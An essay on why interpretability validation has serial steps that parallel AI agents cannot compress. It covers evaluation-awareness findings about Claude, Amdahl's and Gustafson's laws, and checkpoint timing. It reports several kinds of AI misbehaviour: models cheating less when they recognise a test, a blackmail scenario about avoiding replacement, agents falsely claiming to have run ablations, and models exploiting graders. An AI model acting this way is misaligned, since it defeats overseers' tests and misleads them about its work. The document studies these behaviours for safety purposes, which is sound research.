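# Serial steps in interpretability validation that parallel AI research agents cannot compress

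## What has to be done before an interpretability result can be trusted

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model computes internally. AI developers have begun to use its findings in safety assessments. Before anyone relies on a finding, someone has to validate it by establishing that it is true and that it holds beyond the case where it first appeared. AI agents, which plan and carry out research tasks on their own, can now do much of this validation, and many copies can run at once. But some steps, called serial steps, take as much calendar time with a thousand agents as with one, because they must wait for another step to finish or for something scarce, such as a block of computing time or an expert's attention.

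### Activations, checkpoints and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Its layers revise that list one after another until the last layer predicts the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total, so the activation at a given layer is the token's original numbers plus everything the earlier layers have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

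What each layer adds depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, so the same sentence produces different activations in different checkpoints of a model.

Nobody can read an activation directly, because it has thousands of entries and a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers usually handle this with a dictionary, a learned set of directions, a few of which can be added together in the right proportions to approximate any given activation. They usually obtain one by training a sparse autoencoder, a simple network that learns to rebuild activations from as few directions as possible. Ideally each direction stands for one concept, but a person or a model still has to work out which one by looking at the texts that activate the direction most. A natural language autoencoder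 skips that step by using two language models, one trained to turn an activation into a short English text and the other trained to turn the text back into the activation.

### An example: does Claude know when it is taking a test?

An interpretability claim links something inside a model to a concept people can describe. Roughly, the claim is that the model represents that concept on inputs of a certain kind. Stronger versions add that the representation affects what the model does.

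In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* made a claim of this kind about Claude, the company's language model. SWE-bench Verified is a popular set of programming problems used to measure a model's capability. On 26% of them, the texts from a natural language autoencoder indicated that Claude recognised the problem as a test. The figure was under 1% for real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

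*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, describes how the team measured this in one model, Claude Opus 4.6. They drew 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and had the tool explain the activation at each token. A language model grader then flagged any explanation that referred to an evaluation. A single flag was enough to count the transcript as aware. So 26% is the share of problems with at least one flagged explanation, not the model's own estimate of the odds that it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the one-in-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare conditions.

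The rule also magnifies small errors. If a fraction p of explanations were falsely flagged, independently of one another, a share 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ of transcripts would count as aware even if the model never suspected anything. A p of 0.6% would produce the full 26%. The share for real conversations was under 1%, which implies a p below about 0.02%, so the error rate can't be that high everywhere, but errors could still occur mainly on benchmark text. One flagged explanation from SWE-bench reads "Consistent with swebench task format". The activation may have carried Claude's recognition of a test, or it may have encoded only a bug report in a familiar style, from which the tool guessed the benchmark's name. The tool started out as a copy of Claude, so it presumably knows the benchmark too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the tool could in principle infer more than an activation contains.

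### What the claim would need to support a safety decision

Developers test how a model behaves before they release it, but those tests are less useful if the model behaves differently when it notices them. There is some evidence that this happens. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the top of the prompt described the environment as a benchmark. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this and calls it very tentative. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* relies partly on the company's alignment assessment to argue against hidden misalignment, and lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

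The developer has to decide whether to accept good behaviour in tests as evidence about behaviour in use. A cautious developer can treat a high awareness figure as a warning and act on it, even if the figure is rough. A low figure is reassuring only if the tool rarely misses awareness that is present, and it does miss some. In a simulated scenario where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the tool detected less awareness than Claude openly stated. Most of the 50 random tokens fell outside the short passage where Claude stated its awareness, and even the tokens right next to that passage gave no sign of it.

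Validation has to start with a checkpoint of the model that people will use, because training changes what a model represents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes, simple classifiers that read activations, at successive stages of training. The probes could already separate tests from ordinary use in the base models, did significantly better after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and then levelled off. New models also arrive quickly. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, relays the company's figures for its recent models: 43% of audit transcripts scored as evaluation-aware for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier ones. Those scores come from a different procedure and are not comparable with the 26%, but they vary enough that a number from Opus 4.6 should not be assumed to hold for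 another model.

It then needs a tool that reads that model's activations. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the target model, so the autoencoder cannot be built until some version of the model exists.

Someone must also show that the tool's descriptions are accurate. Its training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards recovering the activation, not describing it correctly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true account of an activation won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts containing one to four falsified claims, where chance is 50%.

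Researchers can check a tool by trying it on a testbed, a model or dataset whose right answer they know in advance. It is hard to build one for awareness of testing, because no one can observe what a model believes. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) got around this by building a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Their version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B puts a section sign in its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test, and its reasoning mostly doesn't mention this. They then tested whether three families of interpretability tools could predict the sign from the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 over four benchmarks, and scored near chance on at least one of them.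 The study did not include natural language autoencoders, the tool behind the 26% figure, but that tool has passed a different test. Agents equipped with it uncovered the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 in 12% to 15% of attempts, against under 3% for agents with other tools. This is encouraging evidence that the tool can help find hidden motives, but it doesn't show how well the tool detects awareness of testing in a much stronger model.

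Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known answers for Opus 4.6, so they ran experiments that should push the model's belief in a predictable direction. Besides comparing tests with real use, they rewrote test prompts to look more natural, so that a chemistry exam question became a message from someone with a lab result to interpret. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise. They also steered the model by adding a direction to its activations that stands for "this is a test". Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so the prompt's format cannot explain these changes. But the result shows only that the tool can detect a signal the researchers added themselves.

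None of these experiments measures how awareness affects behaviour, and the safety decision depends on that effect. Barez and colleagues describe the standard way to test whether an internal component is necessary for a behaviour, which is to disable the component and see how much of the behaviour disappears. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives neither the direction nor the size of awareness's effect on behaviour.

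People have to review the work, especially where a model's judgment has replaced theirs. Two members of the Anthropic team graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%. The grader could therefore be wrong on the other 3%, five times the error rate that could produce the whole 26%. People also have to check what agents report about their own work. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about using agents for this kind of research, Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablations, experiments that switch off part of a model, when their code contained none.

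The last requirement is replication, which means obtaining the finding again by a check that could have failed independently of the first. There is a partial replication in UK AI Security Institute work that Donnelly and colleagues cite. The institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, while the rate of unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The check used no interpretability tool, and its result is consistent with Opus 4.6 recognising more tests than it mentions, but it does not confirm the 26% figure.

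An outside team would need Opus 4.6's activations to replicate the finding about Claude. Lek, Xia and colleagues replicated the method, but not the finding, by training natural language autoencoders on open models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report using only the report itself (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic has since announced employee-like access for a METR team (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), which may make a real replication possible.

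### Which steps must wait, and which can start early

The checkpoint comes first, and work on the tool can't start without at least an early version of it. A team can try the tool on a testbed only once it has both. It can run its experiments before that test is finished, but it may have to discard the results if the tool does badly. Review can't start until there are results. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, and it sets the shortest possible elapsed time for the whole campaign.

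Before the final checkpoint arrives, researchers can build testbeds from open or older models, write the realistic versions of test prompts, and calibrate the grader by hand on a previous model. They can often begin training the tool too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically start theirs from a checkpoint taken before or early in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. The tools appear to work on other versions of the same model, but the team did not study this carefully, so someone would have to check it on the final checkpoint. Replication has to be independent, but a second team can do it alongside the first if it settles on the same question in advance and has access to the model.

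Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that training an autoencoder for longer made it worse at some auditing tasks even as its reconstructions kept improving. A team therefore needs its testbed ready during training to know when to stop. Some of their tasks also depend on the audited model's weaknesses. One kind asks for facts that Qwen3-8B can infer from a text but cannot report, and it is much less useful with Claude Opus 4.8, which usually reports them. Teams may therefore also have to wait for the new model before they can build that part of a testbed.

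Experiments proceed in successive rounds of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment and reading the result. When early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the tool's explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. That led researchers to look for badly translated training data, which they found. They could hardly have started that search before reading the explanations.

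### What agents change

Agents make the labour within each of these steps cheap and plentiful. A language model wrote the 164,470 fictional documents used to make Donnelly and colleagues' model organism, and another rewrote the prompts for Anthropic's realism experiment. Tan reports that general-purpose coding agents can already carry out interpretability experiments when instructed, and that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting their output.

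Speeding up part of a project does not always finish it sooner. Suppose a tool takes three weeks to train and a testbed takes two weeks to build by hand, and both start on the same day. If agents build the testbed in an afternoon, they save about two weeks of work, but the test still has to wait for the tool. Even when agents speed up work on the critical path, the share of time that goes to serial steps limits how much time they can save, according to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering.

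Calendar time matters because safety decisions have deadlines. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report on the model, is from February 2026, and the 26% figure came out in May. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include the awareness check in future pre-release audits, where a result that came three months late would be too late to inform the decision. People scheduling such a campaign therefore need to know how much sooner the last step can finish.

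## How to calculate the most that parallel agents can save

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued against building computers from many parallel processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl (1967) thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve this overhead, to 20%, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, or about 13%. The machine could therefore run only five to seven times faster than a sequential one, however fast the rest of the work became.

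### Amdahl's law

His paper has no equations, but it is easy to turn the argument into one. Suppose serial steps take up a fraction s of the time that one agent would need for a project. The rest, 1 − s, divides evenly among N agents and so takes (1 − s)/N. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. With s = 10%, a project that takes one agent 100 days goes like this:

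| Agents | Elapsed time (days) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves about 19 hours, while halving the time the serial steps take would save five days. Amdahl similarly argued that effort spent on parallel speed in computers is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

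The formula also works backwards, which helps in judging a claimed speedup. If N agents or machines give a speedup of S, then

s = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

SkyPilot, a vendor of software for running AI jobs in the cloud, gave a coding agent 16 GPUs and had it improve a small training script. The agent took about 8 hours to reach a result that took a simulated sequential search about 72 hours. A ninefold speedup on 16 GPUs implies a serial fraction of about 5%, and so a maximum speedup of about 19 times with any number of GPUs. This estimate is rough because the baseline was simulated and the agent searched differently when it had more GPUs. For example, it tried six model widths in one round, while a sequential search would have needed six rounds.

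Even 1/s is optimistic, because agents that work together slow each other down. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would do the work of 1.8, since both would sometimes need the same part of it. If each agent added a tenth of a day of coordination to the 100-day project, the elapsed time with N agents would be 10 + 90/N + N/10 days. It would be lowest with 30 agents, at 16 days, and rise to about 21 days with 100. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI, cites Brooks's law from software engineering, under which communication overhead grows faster than in this example, with the square of the team's size.

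### Steps that speed up by different amounts

Few validation steps are purely serial or perfectly parallel. Let step i take a fraction fᵢ of the original elapsed time, and let agents speed it up by a factor kᵢ. If the steps run one after another, then

speedup = 1 / (f₁/k₁ + f₂/k₂ + …)

A serial step has a k of 1, but k can also fall below 1, for instance if agents produce so many claims that reviewing them takes longer than before.

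The following campaign is an assumed example. Its numbers are not measurements and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Original days | Days with unlimited agents | Speedup of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the dictionary | 14 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Build the testbeds | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Run the experiments | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Review by people | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Replicate | 26 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Whole campaign, in sequence | 150 | 42 | 3.6 |

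The schedule as a whole speeds up by a factor of 3.6. Averaging the factors in the last column, weighted by original days, gives 6.1. This is too high because the average gives most weight to the experiments, which take up little of the new schedule. Review hardly speeds up, so its share of elapsed time grows from 13% to 36%.

The 42 days that remain with unlimited agents are 28% of the original 150, so the serial fraction s is 0.28. If the other 108 days divide evenly among the agents, ten agents finish the campaign in about 53 days. A hundred finish it in about 43, close to the 42-day minimum.

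### Finding the critical path

So far every step has waited for the one before, but some steps can overlap. Engineers at the chemical company du Pont had the same problem with construction projects in the 1950s, and Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described a way to handle it that they had used on projects of up to 1,600 jobs. The planner writes down how long each job takes and which jobs it has to wait for. A job can start when the last of those jobs finishes:

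earliest start = the largest value of (earliest start + duration) among the jobs it waits for

Working forward from the first job gives the earliest possible finishing date. Some jobs can slip a little without delaying anything else, and Kelley and Walker called this slack "float". A job without float is critical, meaning that any delay to it delays the whole project.

They also gave each job a "crash duration", the shortest time it could take with extra labour or better equipment. For example, ten men might be available for a job with working space for only five. Waiting for materials or for authorisation to spend money counted as a job with its own duration. A validation schedule likewise needs to include the wait for a block of computing time or for a reviewer, even though nobody does any work in the meantime.

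Suppose that in the assumed campaign the experiments need both the dictionary and the testbeds, but that neither of those needs the other. The elapsed time becomes

max(dictionary, testbeds) + experiments + review + replication

With unlimited agents, the total is max(8, 5) + 6 + 15 + 8 = 37 days. The table shows a team that makes one improvement after another.

| Change, on top of those above it | Days | Speedup over 150 days |
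|---|---|---|
| Use unlimited agents, with all steps in sequence | 42 | 3.6 |
| Build the testbeds while the dictionary trains | 37 | 4.1 |
| Cut review from 15 days to 5 | 27 | 5.6 |
| Cut dictionary training from 8 days to 2 | 24 | 6.3 |
| Build the testbeds before the campaign starts | 21 | 7.1 |

Cutting review by ten days brings the finish forward by ten days, because review is on the critical path throughout. Cutting dictionary training by six days brings it forward by only three, because the dictionary is ready on day 2 but the experiments still have to wait until day 5 for the testbeds. The order of the changes also matters, since building the testbeds beforehand saves three days as the last change in this list but would have saved nothing while the dictionary took eight days.

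Agents account for only part of the 7.1 speedup. A team without agents could also build its testbeds beforehand, and it would then need 14 + 60 + 20 + 26 = 120 days. The speedup over that schedule is 5.7. The five days of testbed building still happen, but before the measured period begins. A claimed speedup therefore means little without a starting date and a sensible schedule for comparison.

These totals are also less certain than single estimates make them look. Kelley and Walker considered jobs of uncertain length, where a step still has to wait for whichever predecessor finishes last. Suppose the dictionary and the testbeds each take either four or eight days, independently and with equal probability. Each takes six days on average, but three times out of four at least one of them takes eight, so the experiments start after seven days on average. Schedules with many parallel branches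 tend to run late for this reason, even when every estimate is correct on average.

The method cannot represent loops, so the schedule has to list experiments that run in rounds as the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. It also has to list some steps twice if the developer replaces the checkpoint halfway through.

### Why shares of labour give the wrong answer

The fractions above are of elapsed time. Developers mostly publish figures about labour or output, which can't be converted into elapsed time at a fixed rate. A reviewer may need only three hours to read a result but not get to it for two weeks. Training a dictionary might take an afternoon of a researcher's time and two weeks of machine time. Agents could take on 95% of the labour hours in such a campaign and barely change its end date.

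Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a more careful measure, which it calls serial labor acceleration. This is how many times faster a company's staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing all AI assistance. The article says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached a factor of four by this measure.

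That number is much better than lines of code, but it still measures labour. If everyone working on a training run thought four times faster, the run itself would take just as long. The share of work that AIs do is even less informative. According to a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, having AIs changes which work a company does. Agents may write thousands of tests that nobody would have written by hand, which raises their share of the work without shortening the critical path.

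### Doing more validation in the same time

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had run three physics simulations on 1,024 processors and measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. The serial fractions were 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200. The Sandia team exceeded that limit because it enlarged the problems as it added processors, and almost all the added work was parallel.

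Let s′ be the share of the parallel run's time that goes to serial work. A single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long to do everything the parallel run did, so

scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′)N

With 100 agents and a serial share of 10%, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 90, while Amdahl's gives 9.2. The results differ because Amdahl's s is a share of the time one agent would take, while Gustafson's s′ is a share of the time 100 agents take. Serial work that fills 10% of the 100-agent run would fill only about 0.1% of the one-agent run, and with that share Amdahl's formula also gives about 90. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, concluded that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misreading them.

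Gustafson's version is often the natural one for safety work, because a developer with a fixed release date mainly wants to know how much checking can happen before it. A hundred agents could try a tool on a hundred testbeds in the time one agent needs for one. The result would be considerably more trustworthy, though it would arrive no sooner.

The gain in coverage is usually smaller than the gain in work done. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA technical report, warns against confusing the two, because in many scientific problems the work grows faster than the size of the problem. An interpretability team that wants to test every pair among n directions in a dictionary needs about n²/2 experiments, so a hundred times as many experiments cover only ten times as many directions. And if the release is 20 days away but the critical path takes 21 days, no number of agents will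 complete even one validation before then.

### How much of the serial part will stay serial

Both formulas take the serial part as given. The real disagreement is about how big it is, and whether better AI can shrink it.

In one toy model, alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 come in four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anything that brings it two years closer is a disaster, even if it also gets all 900 parallel person-years done immediately.

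The model also shows that the serial share of labour can understate the maximum speedup. One person would need 1,000 years and an unlimited number would need 25, so the maximum speedup is 40. Using the serial share of person-years, 100/1,000, as the serial fraction would give a maximum of 10. That is too low because the four long chunks can run in parallel, which the critical path takes into account.

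Nobody measured the 25 years, and the case for long chunks rests on the history of mathematics and physics, where a field sometimes needed a new generation of researchers to replace subtly wrong concepts. Critics answered that theory is unusually serial and that engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime. Interpretability validation looks closer to engineering than to theory. The model's author gave his clearest example of parallel alignment work as a large number of people studying an AI's mind with good transparency tools, though he doubted that the field would get that far.

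Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, makes a more general argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He starts with the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He argues that AI research has the same difficulty for two separate reasons. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some of their computations must wait for earlier ones. More hardware allows more experiments at once, but only something like a faster chip shortens each experiment. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

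Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as the software that coordinates Anthropic's teams of agents, or a simulator on which engineers can test many factory changes at once. In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the parallelization technology. The technology therefore limits how many agents are useful at any given moment, but that limit can rise. He expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in the limit, since copies of an AI can start with identical knowledge and share their logs and code. But the copies also share their biases, so a hundred of them may be worth much less than a hundred different researchers. He argues that forecasters need to measure the limit, but does not claim that it will prevent explosive progress.

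Some evidence suggests that coordination raises the value of extra agents. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a system of research agents that, among other things, optimise kernels, the small programs that run on GPUs. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared their experience and took specialised roles produced kernels with less delay than agents exploring independently, by 1.9% to 27.5%. In *ENPIRE* (2026), adding agents greatly shortened the search for a good way to control a robot, but each new agent came with its own robot, so the experiment increased the scarce resource along with the labour. The team also recorded the share of elapsed time in which the robots and GPUs were busy. This would be useful for validation teams to measure too, because if their GPUs are already running nearly all the time, more agents will only lengthen the queue.

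Trammell proposes finding the ceiling directly by giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. At some point the extra agents will mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. He suggests using the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. METR (2026) describes an existing public contest of this sort, in which the goal is to train a language model to a set standard on eight GPUs in the shortest possible time, and counts four recent contributions from AI agents as of April 2026.

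Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar small-scale experiment in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. They gave the same budget either to one agent or to four agents working separately. On two optimisation puzzles and a kernel task, the four agents did better by 10% to 21% on average. On a fourth task, improving the training of a small language model, they did no better than one. Progress slowed in both set-ups as the agents kept building on their earlier attempts with smaller and smaller edits. Teams of four that saw each other's work, and periodically wiped their memory and restarted from the best solution so far, beat the separate agents by 10% on average.

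A better arrangement of the agents removed some of the slowdown, so at least part of it came from how they worked, much as Trammell's account would predict. But the experiment used only four agents, so it can't show the upper limit on the speedup. It also held money fixed rather than time, and four agents that split a budget might finish in about a quarter of the time, so an equal score could still mean a useful time saving for someone with a deadline. All four tasks also have an automatic score, which interpretability claims usually lack.

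### The argument over AI 2027

AI 2027 is a forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve it. Its model starts with an estimate that humans alone would need well over a century to get from today's systems to superintelligence. It then divides the time for each stage by how much AI would speed up the research, a factor of 5 at the first major milestone and eventually 2,000, which reduces the total to a few years.

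*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that very large speedups are possible only if practically every part of the research speeds up. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI fails to speed up ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the workload, so the whole can go at most 100 times faster. A 2,000-fold speedup would cut the 150-day validation campaign to 108 minutes, including review.

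Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the forecast's later milestones already rule out such gaps. A "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition better than the best human at the whole job, and it is also faster. If the available computing power supports 900 times the human labour, a company can run 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times faster. Even if ten activities gain nothing from larger numbers, the AIs still finish them in a thirtieth of the time, and the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000. A low ceiling would then have to come from something other than the researchers, such as a shortage of computing power. The essay's author largely accepted this and said that he had applied Amdahl's law because he misunderstood the milestones. Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that the forecast's factors are too high.

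Another reply is that plentiful work can substitute for scarce work. AI 2027 itself gives the example of an AI that runs experiments no faster than people do but is much better at choosing them. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law appears to limit the speedup to a factor of two. Better choices could raise that limit, because the company would need fewer experiments to make the same progress. The essay responds that this works only for some bottlenecks, since research involves many different activities.

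How much this matters depends on how easily one kind of work replaces another. METR (2026) ran into the question when it converted the share of time that researchers spend on coding into an overall gain. One of the models it used is the Cobb-Douglas function from economics:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If β, the share of time spent on coding, is one half and coding becomes eight times faster while nothing else changes, the Cobb-Douglas function predicts that output rises by a factor of 2.8. Amdahl's formula gives 1.8. With infinitely fast coding, Amdahl's formula stops at 2, while the Cobb-Douglas function has no limit because it assumes that enough extra code can make up for any shortage of other work. Scheduling a validation campaign on that assumption would be reckless. Still, Amdahl's formula can underestimate the gain if a team did some of the slow work only because it was convenient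 when coding was slower.

One thought experiment imagines SlowCorp, a company with the same total computing power as a leading AI developer but a fifth of the staff, none of them better than average, and one fiftieth of the working time. Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than the leading developer. If they are right, a company with the same computing power but researchers who are 50 times faster, 50 times more numerous and all world-class should achieve far more than today's developers, unless there is something special about today's mix of labour and computing. The proposer's best guess for that company is a speedup of about 20 times.

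One critic observed that SlowCorp gets only a week, which is less time than an ordinary large training run takes. Some of its failure would come from using methods designed for a different balance of people and machines, and a company that had always worked under these limits would have developed better ones. Another critic pointed out that a thousand research groups might well find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that researchers' speed matters more than their number. Under a harsh assumption about duplication, 50 times as many workers help only as much as making each worker about five times faster, but the imagined researchers are also 50 times faster.

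### What the replies mean for computation and for people

Faster agents can shorten steps in a validation campaign that adding more agents cannot. They write the code for the next experiment and read its results sooner, which reduces the time in each round when all other work has to wait. Suppose that three of the six days of experiments in the assumed campaign are agents' own thinking and coding, done one step after another. Making the agents 30 times faster reduces those three days to about two and a half hours, and shortens the campaign from 21 days to about 18.

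The other three days are computation. Faster agents can't make GPUs run faster, but agents with good judgment might substitute it for some of the computation, by settling a question with one well-chosen run instead of five or screening ideas on a small model before trying them on a large one. Greenblatt thinks that better judgment and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. His estimate is for AI research as a whole, where researchers are free to pursue whatever works. A validation team has less freedom because its claim is about one particular model. If it needs a dictionary for that model, it can look for a training method that uses less computation, but it can't replace the dictionary with experiments on other models.

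Steps that depend on people are even harder to speed up. The superhuman researchers in AI 2027 speed up everything because they are defined as leaving nothing for humans to do, and the comparison with slow corporations also assumes that the whole staff is replaced. Neither applies to a step that exists so that a person can check the machines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a model of economic growth. In the long run, research capacity in the model grows either at the rate of effective computing power or at the rate at which human-only tasks limit research less as their share shrinks, whichever is slower.

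Agents can still shorten review by discarding weak claims early or by presenting evidence so that people can check it quickly. Otherwise, a developer can shorten review only by adding reviewers or by deciding that some claims no longer need a reviewer. In the 18-day version of the campaign, review takes five days, and it would still take five if the agents became another thousand times faster.

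## Waiting for the model checkpoint

Researchers can't test a claim about a model's activations until the model's weights exist, because the activations depend on the weights. They have to wait for the developer to finish the training run or, if they are an outside team, to grant access. Adding agents to the validation team doesn't make either happen sooner.

Researchers also usually have more than one checkpoint to wait for. A model first learns to predict text in pretraining, and post-training then turns it into an assistant through example answers and reinforcement learning. Developers save snapshots along the way and may start using one long before the final version exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives 24 February as the date the first early version became available to staff. The card came out on 7 April, 42 days later. In between, staff and monitoring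 systems detected a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions, and the company adjusted the training several times in response.

A good finding about an early checkpoint can complicate validation by leading the developer to change the training, because the finding then describes a model that nobody will use.

### What post-training changes

Anthropic took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and was overeager more often, but its deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. The comparison is rough because a pretrained model has no natural way of behaving in a long coding session, and the shortened transcripts may already hint at misbehaviour.

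The internal changes were harder to follow. The effect on behaviour of a single feature (a direction in a dictionary) often changed over post-training. Changes in how active a feature was showed no clear relation to its effect. A claim that a feature represents a concept might therefore still hold after post-training even if the stronger claim that it drives a behaviour does not.

Measured rates can also change from one checkpoint to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 examines "grader awareness", a model's recognition that its work will be graded. In the coding environments where a model could most easily exploit its grader, all three of Anthropic's measures of this awareness rose during training, so a figure from an early snapshot would have been too low for a later one. The analysis used a version that differs from the final Mythos 5 in important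 ways, and Anthropic is not confident that the final model followed the same course.

Comparing test scores is not a safe way to decide whether two checkpoints are similar enough. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed three open models with about a billion parameters each through pretraining. One of them, OLMo-1B, mostly stopped improving at subject-verb agreement after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion.

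For another model, Pythia-1B, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the agreement task at checkpoints of 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. One feature, which responds to the word fragment "man", had 52% of its total effect at the first checkpoint, 1% at the second and 46% at the third. A team that had studied only the middle checkpoint would have dismissed it. These percentages don't show how large the effect was. Pretraining from 1 to 286 billion tokens also probably changes a model much more than the last weeks of post-training do.

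### Wait, start early or rehearse

A team can wait for the final checkpoint, start on an intermediate one and recheck its results later, or practice on an earlier model. If it waits, all its results will be about the final checkpoint, but it can't start any work that needs activations until training ends.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers began studying Mythos Preview before the model was final. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a post-training snapshot that Anthropic does not identify, using one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They built their activation verbalizer, the half of a natural language autoencoder that turns activations into text, from an earlier version of the model. They then analysed several early versions, and Anthropic warns that the behaviour it describes may not fully represent that of the final model.

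Later models show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes agents that used a natural language autoencoder to look for gaps between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. All the activations in that analysis came from one early snapshot, whereas most of the alignment tests used the final one. With Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic ran probes on every reinforcement learning transcript for most of post-training, so the monitoring kept pace with training. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early checkpoints for cybersecurity tests.

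The difference probably exists because a behavioural test needs only a working model, while most interpretability work also needs a tool fitted to that model. Whatever the reason, anyone deciding whether to release the final model should treat findings from early snapshots as evidence about a similar but different model.

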